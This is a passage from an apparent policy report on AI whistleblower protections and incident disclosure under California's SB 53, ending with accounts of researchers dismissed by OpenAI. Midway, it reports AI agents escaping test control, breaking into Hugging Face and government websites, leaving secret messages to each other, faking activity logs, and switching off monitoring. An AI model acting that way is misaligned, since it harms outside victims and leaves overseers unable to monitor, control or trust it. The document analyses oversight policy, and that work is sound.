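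Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied appeals-court rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn. Lawsuits rose after the rulings, probably because of the money, since the rulings changed the reward but not the amount of fraud to report. The government also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, which it would have been unlikely to do if the extra suits lacked merit. Dyck and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder method, using the fact that rewards existed for frauds against the government but not for most others. They found that the money increased detection without producing more frivolous suits.

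An earlier version of the rewards paper, from 2019, gave critics more evidence. Only 30% of the suits ended in a settlement, and the whistleblower had first reported the problem inside the company in only half of the suits. But employees were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so going straight to the government was often sensible.

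*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by the same three researchers, traced the later careers of up to 1,168 of these whistleblowers through court papers, a professional networking site and background checks. The 2019 version concluded that the damage was milder than earlier research had suggested and that the rewards seemed to cover it. This group is much larger than the named employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues, but it includes only people who had found a lawyer and filed a suit. It excludes anyone who complained to a manager and lost their job without suing.

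Rewards may also prevent some fraud. In 2011 the SEC began paying for tips under the Dodd-Frank Act, at 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Heemin Lee of CUNY-Baruch College, who published on the programme with Philip Berger in 2022, compared companies exposed to it with companies exposed to state versions of the False Claims Act. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports Lee's conclusion that such schemes can help deter fraud. This result is encouraging but harder to trust than the one about lawsuits, because researchers can't observe fraud that was deterred. They have to infer it from the fraud that came to light or from signs of manipulation in published accounts, and the two groups of companies may differ in other ways.

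Companies worry that rewards draw employees away from internal channels, and the law firm Debevoise warns of this in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The Justice Department now has a pilot reward programme. A company gets credit for confessing only if the department does not already know, so the company and its employee may race each other to report. That race is mostly an advantage for anyone worried about concealment.

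### Reports that somebody has to answer

Whistleblowers usually want someone to fix the problem. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, and the researchers spent one and a half to three hours on each. At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of the cases, although rewards were rarely available. Common deterrents included doubt that anyone would act on the report, social pressure and fear of retaliation.

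Half of these whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information). Only six of the 30 cases involved safety violations, and all 30 people are on the lists because their disclosures succeeded and became famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is small and biased, and say the bias probably explains why just 13% sought anonymity.

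A far larger study supports internal channels. Researchers at George Washington University analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that advises AI insiders, cites this study in *AI Companies*, its call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. The comparison can't establish that the channels prevented the fines, because well-run companies may have both fewer scandals and employees who trust them more.

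Who reads the reports also matters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, surveyed them for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and they listed managers, company lawyers, human resources departments and board members among the recipients. In a reply to a reader of *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI said such a system fails when a report reaches the managers responsible for the misconduct or human resources staff who do not understand it.

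| | What the evidence supports | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Employees rarely won under Sarbanes-Oxley; nobody can count the dismissals it prevented | Yes, but only covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law | Yes, including contractors and former employees | Yes, including contractors |
| A channel with someone obliged to act | More internal reports go with fewer fines, but the cause is unclear | Internal channel with monthly replies and quarterly reports to directors; no clear duty on the Attorney General to act | Internal channels and an AI Office reporting tool; if officials do nothing, the employee may go public | Internal channels, as AIWI reads the bill |
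| Reward | Bigger rewards brought more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share | No | No | No |

The rules for AI therefore leave out the instrument with the best evidence behind it. An employee in California can collect the civil penalty only as compensation for retaliation, so one whose report exposes a serious violation receives nothing if her employer does not retaliate.

### What AI company staff know about their channels

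In August 2025, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, appeared on *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and described early results from an anonymous survey of people at frontier developers. About 55% of respondents worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed or where to find it. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. Respondents strongly supported having a single dedicated place to report.

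AIWI sent survey links for each company through its own contacts, then issued a public call for responses. Its campaign page quotes two respondents, one of whom felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures, but does not say how many people took part. The 55% could therefore be 11 people out of 20 or 110 out of 200. People who know a whistleblowing charity, or who answer its appeal, are also unlikely to be typical employees, although they probably know more about reporting channels than their colleagues do.

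These answers date from before SB 53 took effect. Developers now have to tell covered employees about their rights, so awareness in California has probably improved, though trust in the government may not have.

AIWI is running a newer survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, to catch impostors. AIWI says it will publish a report.

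Other research suggests that many people never reach a reporting channel. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes in-depth interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. The engineers could readily identify problems with the systems they built, but many lacked the authority or support to do anything about them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. A law against retaliation offers little help with that fear, because a worker can look foolish in front of colleagues without the employer doing anything.

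### Why hazard research is harder to report than fraud

Fraud is illegal, and it leaves financial records that an investigator can check. If an employee says that a company booked sales it never made, the investigator can look for the customers. But an employee who says that an AI model is too dangerous to release is usually making a judgement about the future, and an equally honest colleague may disagree.

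Later events may not settle the argument either, a problem that an accountant who reports false invoices doesn't have. Suppose 20 researchers at different companies each correctly report that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. On average, 19 of them will see no disaster, and their managers will say they exaggerated.

Whistleblowers in the fraud studies also tend to know more than an AI researcher might. In at least 90% of the cases that Beri and Baker collected, the whistleblower understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. AI developers increasingly restrict access to information, so a researcher may have seen one alarming test without knowing whether another team has already fixed the problem. The respondents who doubted their own judgement were probably right to do so. If the officials who decided Sarbanes-Oxley cases wanted more precision from people reporting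 fraud, they would have been very dissatisfied with a probability estimate based on incomplete evidence.

Rewards would transfer least well to AI. They are normally a share of the money that the government recovers, so someone who reports a hazard that breaks no law would normally get nothing. If the company has broken a law, the reward depends on the fine. At the SEC's rate of 10 to 30%, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would yield $100,000 to $300,000, which is not much for a senior researcher who could lose her career and her shares. In Europe, a fine of 3% of turnover on a company with $10 billion in sales would be $300 million, and a reward at the same rate would be at least $30 million. A reward that large would encourage employees to report, but it would also give them a strong reason to present an uncertain result as certain.

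In hazard research, false statements most resemble fraud. If a developer tells the public that its tests found no serious risk and the test records show one, an investigator can compare the two without having to determine how dangerous the model is. SB 53 already prohibits such statements about catastrophic risk, so a reward for reporting them would require a larger fine but no new definition of danger.

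## What AI developers have disclosed under the rules

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, ten and a half months after SB 53 took effect. He accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, but he based the case on older laws about business conduct and public nuisances. People had already learned a good deal about what OpenAI's models did that summer, but from the victim of an attack, journalists and OpenAI itself rather than from any report that SB 53 requires.

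### Who has to comply

SB 53 does not require developers to register, so outsiders have to work out which companies count as large frontier developers. Google and Meta clearly exceed the revenue threshold of $500 million a year. The computing threshold is harder to check because companies rarely publish how much computation they used to develop a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI very probably exceed both thresholds, but outsiders could easily misjudge a smaller company near either one.

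California also has choices to make as it puts the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead writer Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, discusses several, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. One of the thirteen now works at OES, which will make some of those choices, and another works at Anthropic, which will be subject to them.

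At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The public can check whether a company has posted a framework and a transparency report. But only the state can check the quarterly summaries on internal use and the incident reports, so the public can't tell whether a company has sent any, or how many.

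Outsiders can check even less in Europe, because they do not see the Model Reports, and the Commission's requests to a company will normally stay private.

### Scores for transparency

Researchers were scoring developers on what they publish before either set of rules applied. The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates each company on 100 kinds of information about its main model and its business. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored highest in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest.

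The 18-point drop overstates how much disclosure fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed some of its indicators, made others harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores.

Participation may have mattered too. In 2024 the scoring process made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 only seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the researchers had to compile the other six themselves, including those for Anthropic and xAI. If each of those six missed out on 16.6 points, that would lower the average by almost eight points. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that a good part of the drop comes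 from changes in who took part and how the researchers scored them.

The index came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline but can't be used to judge the law's effects. Much of what it measures also has little to do with hazards. In 2024 the companies scored lowest on disclosing the resources they used to build their models, such as data and computing power. They satisfied 46% of those indicators, compared with 65% of the indicators on what happens after release. A company could therefore raise its score considerably by describing its training data without disclosing a worrying experiment.

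A 2026 review by the nonprofit Partnership on AI comes closer to covering hazard research. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to judge 13 providers. They looked at whether the providers report incidents and whether they share research on their models' effects on society, which could include the slow harms that SB 53 leaves out. But outside reviewers can't score a study they don't know exists, so a company that publishes three reassuring studies and withholds a fourth may look better than one that publishes nothing.

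Scoring the frameworks avoids part of this problem, because the scores are meant to assess what a framework commits the company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes this approach and argues that public scores can put pressure on companies that care about their reputation with recruits and regulators, and let outsiders see whether a company's promises get weaker over time. It also points out that SB 53 fines a developer for violating its own framework but leaves it legally unclear what counts as a violation, which makes those promises difficult to enforce.

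### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

That difficulty arose in practice within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Days later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53.

According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The safety report OpenAI published with the model had said the safeguards were necessary only when high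 cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously over long periods.

On the Midas Project's reading, a model that is very good at hacking needs the safeguards, while on OpenAI's reading it needs them only if it can also act on its own for a long time.

OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule all along, but it explained that rule in a document that accompanied the release, when it already needed the narrower reading. A company that "clarifies" its framework can argue that it has made no change and so need not justify one in public. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it, which gives that party a reason to write clearly. SB 53 does not direct courts to read frameworks this way, and without such a rule a developer gains by being vague.

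The act's good-faith exception covers statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so OpenAI could have made an honest mistake about its own rule and still have broken the law.

Even so, the Midas Project made its accusation without leaked papers, by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published and finding what looked like a contradiction. Nobody could have done this with the cigarette companies' Frank Statement, which promised to put health first without naming any test that a company could fail. The method works for promises about safeguards but works badly for research findings, because an outsider has nothing to compare a published finding with.

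In his November lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, but the suit concerns the company's loss of control over its agents during testing, which turned out to be a much bigger problem.

### When the public learned of the attacks

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day.

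One day is very quick compared with the ten years or more that the public waited to hear about DeNoble's rats. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because the victim had already gone public and had evidence on its own servers. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

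Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it should have noticed the attack sooner. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, but the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

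SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so missing a sign of an incident is very different from ignoring one. A developer that monitors its models closely will face the deadline sooner, while one that monitors them poorly may never discover the incident and can truthfully say it had nothing to report.

Other incidents took longer to become public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that this happened during misconfigured tests, the first of them in April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

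Bonta's complaint also covers an OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government website for health statistics in June, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the models reached non-public data.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Public account | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
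|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, by OpenAI's account; it had noticed irregular activity in May | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | No, according to OES, though the deception clause is arguable |
| OpenAI's agent and the Australian health statistics portal | June 2026 | After the Hugging Face attack, as Bonta tells it | California's complaint on 16 November, if not earlier | Probably not, unless it involved injury or serious deception |
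| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Anthropic on 30 July | No, according to Mission Local |

Journalists found at least one case before the company spoke about it. On 4 September, Reuters connected OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Later in September, OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The disclosure followed a review of unexpected behaviour by OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

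Anthropic's record is better on this evidence because it disclosed its three breaches itself. But Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September, so a company can be candid about what it has found and still give the public an incomplete list.

### Why the attack did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused close to a billion dollars in damage.

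The fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is harder to dismiss. Mission Local, drawing on METR's report, says that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs during an evaluation. The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

OES could still argue that the deception didn't demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the agents were essentially trying to cheat on a test. That is a reasonable argument, but several hundred agents that attack another company and falsify their records look like decent evidence of increased risk to anyone worried about loss of control. An OES spokesperson correctly told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable",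 but that doesn't address the deception.

A less famous case fits the definition better. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the agents were in internal use, the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply. Whether OpenAI had to notify OES would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much danger that revealed. If it did notify OES, that report is confidential.

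The Legislature chose this narrow scope when it amended the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, noted that New York's bill covered potential harm from hacking as well as actual harm. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends California's approach for basing rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. An emergency office that receives a report on every minor break-in might also overlook a serious one. But after July, agents that escape from a test and attack strangers are a demonstrated risk, and the act still does not clearly require anyone to report them.

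Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but the bill would at least have required annual outside audits.

On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget called this a "surprising 180" because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Diario TI more cautiously calls the request a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom complained about fragmented state rules without mentioning SB 53.

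The proposal would address companies' failure to notice their own incidents. But in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor for such conduct and doesn't say whom a developer should tell when it finds any.

The European rules might have required more. Diario TI reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. If OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol on the European market, the Code of Practice required it to update its Model Report once it had reason to doubt its argument that the model's risks were acceptable. The model's attack on another company looks like such a reason. But the attack came three weeks before the Commission could punish companies for failing to send an update.

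### What the Attorney General obtained

OES mostly receives what developers send. Members of the public can also contact it about catastrophic-risk incidents (CalMatters, 2025), so a victim like Hugging Face could in principle report an incident that a developer has not. OES's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. If only a few companies file reports, readers may be able to guess who did what, which gives OES a reason to keep the summary vague.

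California's Attorney General can demand answers from AI developers. In September, Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and around the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about its cybersecurity incidents more generally, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also describes an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and a request for information from the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's.

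During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

Beyond that, Bonta complains, OpenAI sent blog posts, other public information, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. He also says it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI denies obstructing him and says it has briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can brief an office several times without handing over its internal records.

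The lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on either claim.

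He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, 1/400 of SB 53's maximum fine. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities he has named. The total could be much higher if the court counted a misleading statement that reached millions of customers as many violations.

Unlike SB 53, the older Unfair Competition Law isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so it could also apply to a company that lied about whether its chatbot makes people dependent. At least eight other states are already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including children, the Associated Press reports. Ordinary consumer law may matter more than SB 53 for slow harms like tobacco's.

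A trial could also reveal documents, as the tobacco lawsuits did. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's records, might give a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial would prevent this. A quick settlement with OpenAI might produce better safeguards but keep the records closed.

### What voluntary candour can show

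OpenAI has itself published much that Bonta now holds against it. In October it disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Unlike the cigarette companies, AI developers have also reported unflattering results, in their system cards, that no law required them to disclose.

Some of these disclosures do a company little harm. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that giving the model internet access can lead to leaked credentials and to attacks through instructions hidden in web pages. Customers can limit those risks by choosing which sites the model may visit, so OpenAI benefits from telling them. Whether a company discloses a finding that customers can do nothing about, and that might delay a launch, is a much better test of its candour.

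Readers can't tell from system cards what share of such findings a developer publishes. If one developer got ten alarming results in a year and published them all, while another got 40 and published ten, their system cards would look equally frank. The 80 losses of control show how far published cases can fall short of the total, though the unpublished ones may not have been concealed, because OpenAI may have identified many of them only when it went back through its records after July.

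*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. But it argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use their frameworks and reports against them if their claims turn out to be false. It also suggests that public reports need not be burdensome, since companies can adapt the summaries they already send to the state.

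Bonta's lawsuit supports the first part of this argument. He uses OpenAI's earlier warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to show that it could have foreseen this one, and its assurances about secure testing to show that it misled people. But the lawsuit also shows other developers that candour can be used against them. A company deserves legal trouble for an assurance that proves false, but not for a warning or an honest report that monitoring failed, both of which appear in the case against OpenAI. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish fewer of its failures. OpenAI complains that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and the complaint has some merit if its rivals have had similar failures and said less about them.

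Nearly all of the best-known incidents had a victim outside the company. Hugging Face and the owners of the websites could read their own logs. Bonta also alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. In a case like that, no outsider has logs, and the company decides how much anyone else finds out. The same is true of almost all hazard research, because an experiment that reveals a dangerous ability in an unreleased model leaves no trace on anybody else's computer.

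## What happened to AI employees who spoke up

If the only records of an experiment are on the company's own computers, outsiders will probably learn about it only from an employee. Most of what the public knows about how AI developers treat employees who speak up comes from cases at OpenAI, where several safety researchers have resigned in protest since 2024 and others have lost their jobs.

### Shares in exchange for silence

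In May 2024 journalists found that people who left OpenAI said little about it because of their exit agreements. These barred them from ever criticising the company, or even admitting that the agreement existed, according to *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, an article in the Croatian business magazine Lider. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had earned. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but threatening to take back earned equity is uncommon. At a start-up, that equity can be worth far more than an employee's salary.

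Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. He had quit because he no longer believed that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the press took up the story, Sam Altman admitted that the papers contained a clause about cancelling equity and said that OpenAI was changing it.

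How much Altman knew about the agreements is disputed. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an affidavit that Altman first denied knowing about them and that documents with Altman's signature later surfaced (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*). Markov gave the affidavit to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so he was not a neutral witness. By then, he and eleven other former employees were criticising the company in open court, which the old agreements were meant to prevent.

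OpenAI had clearly created one of the five conditions, insiders who could be silenced. There is much less evidence that the contracts hid any hazard research. The complaints Transformer collected that May were about priorities and resources. Jan Leike, for example, who had co-led the team working on controlling future AI systems, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

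No AI law played a part in the company's retreat, and even SB 53 would override such a contract only where it blocked a protected report.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which criticized gaps in whistleblower law. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns internally and with the public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). Fifteen months later, SB 53 protected some staff who report concerns to officials, but it did not protect disclosures to the public.

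OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports. After the 2008 crisis, the commission had written rules against the tactics companies use to buy silence, while no AI regulator had any such rules. Senator Schatz and other senators noticed that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers requires strict non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers, and they asked whether OpenAI followed those practices itself.

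### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, which he says was normal at the company. He believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board (thezvi's *OpenAI #8*).

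In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation. Outsiders also can't see whether the company had good grounds.

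### Three dismissals in October 2026

The best-documented case began with an argument about chains of thought, the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model. OpenAI's researchers had used this reasoning to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, some AI workers were discussing new designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs.

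Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, circulated Greenblatt's draft among colleagues and by August had helped write a similar one. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised the two to talk. His account appears in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times.

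On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for a leaker. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, the documents in which developers argue that a model is safe.

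The investigators asked all three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord.

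Balesni, Korbak and Wang each report a different explanation. Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak says he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he got no details and nothing in writing.

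OpenAI said that all three researchers had more than once "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter did not mention, but they have not publicly said what the breach was. In the same statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, they said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

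In their letter to the company's safety bodies, the researchers respond to the allegations they had heard about. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they did not leak the Astra story, which had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also say that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, and that OpenAI was making up the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Wang got access to the inbox through recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

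### Which account is more likely?

Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes her case look even odder. The only remaining objection would be to what she did with the inbox, and nobody has published evidence that she did anything with it.

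The company's history also makes many people doubt it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) contrasts the dismissals with Altman's promise, made less than three weeks earlier, to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The contrast is real, although Koch runs AIWI and so has a side in the dispute.

Some evidence also favors OpenAI. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer for slower AI development, and the company didn't dismiss them for it. Security staff questioned other people in the same inquiry, but only three reportedly lost their jobs. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to drop METR, but in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors, with a narrower task than METR had proposed. Employers also have legal reasons not to publish accusations against former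 staff. thezvi, who mostly sides with the researchers, accepts this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. He adds that OpenAI looked worse in 2024 after Aschenbrenner revealed exactly what it had told him, which may have taught it to say less.

The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but they also destroyed what might have been the best proof that there wasn't one. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and a careful employee who wanted to contact the Attorney General would probably use them too. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of Balesni hopes for an innocent explanation, a badly run investigation by people who were paranoid and short of sleep.

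On the public evidence, OpenAI has not justified the dismissals, and the researchers have not shown that it punished them for their views on safety.

### Would SB 53 have protected them?

Balesni, Korbak and Wang were probably all covered employees, because a model's use of deception to escape monitoring is one kind of critical safety incident. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour, and Korbak worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Wang's work on safety cases fits the definition slightly less clearly, and a court that read the definition narrowly might exclude her.

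The main difficulty is that the employees spoke to METR and Redwood Research, which are private organisations. Neither SB 53 nor California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects reports to them.

| What the researcher reportedly did | Who heard it | Would California law protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni argued against designs that hide a model's reasoning | Colleagues, a senior executive and a board member | Possibly, if he described a specific catastrophic danger |
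| Balesni shared his proposal without company secrets | Greenblatt, at Redwood Research | No |
| Korbak warned that METR would get too little access | People inside OpenAI | Only if he connected it with a catastrophic danger or a broken law |
| Korbak discussed the Hugging Face investigation | METR and Greenblatt | No |
| Wang signed a petition for slower development | The public | Not under these two laws |
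| Wang reported opening an email by mistake | The executive | No; she was not reporting a danger or a violation |

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI dismissed them for their contacts with outsiders. Neither law forbids dismissal for that reason, so SB 53 might not help them even if their account is true.

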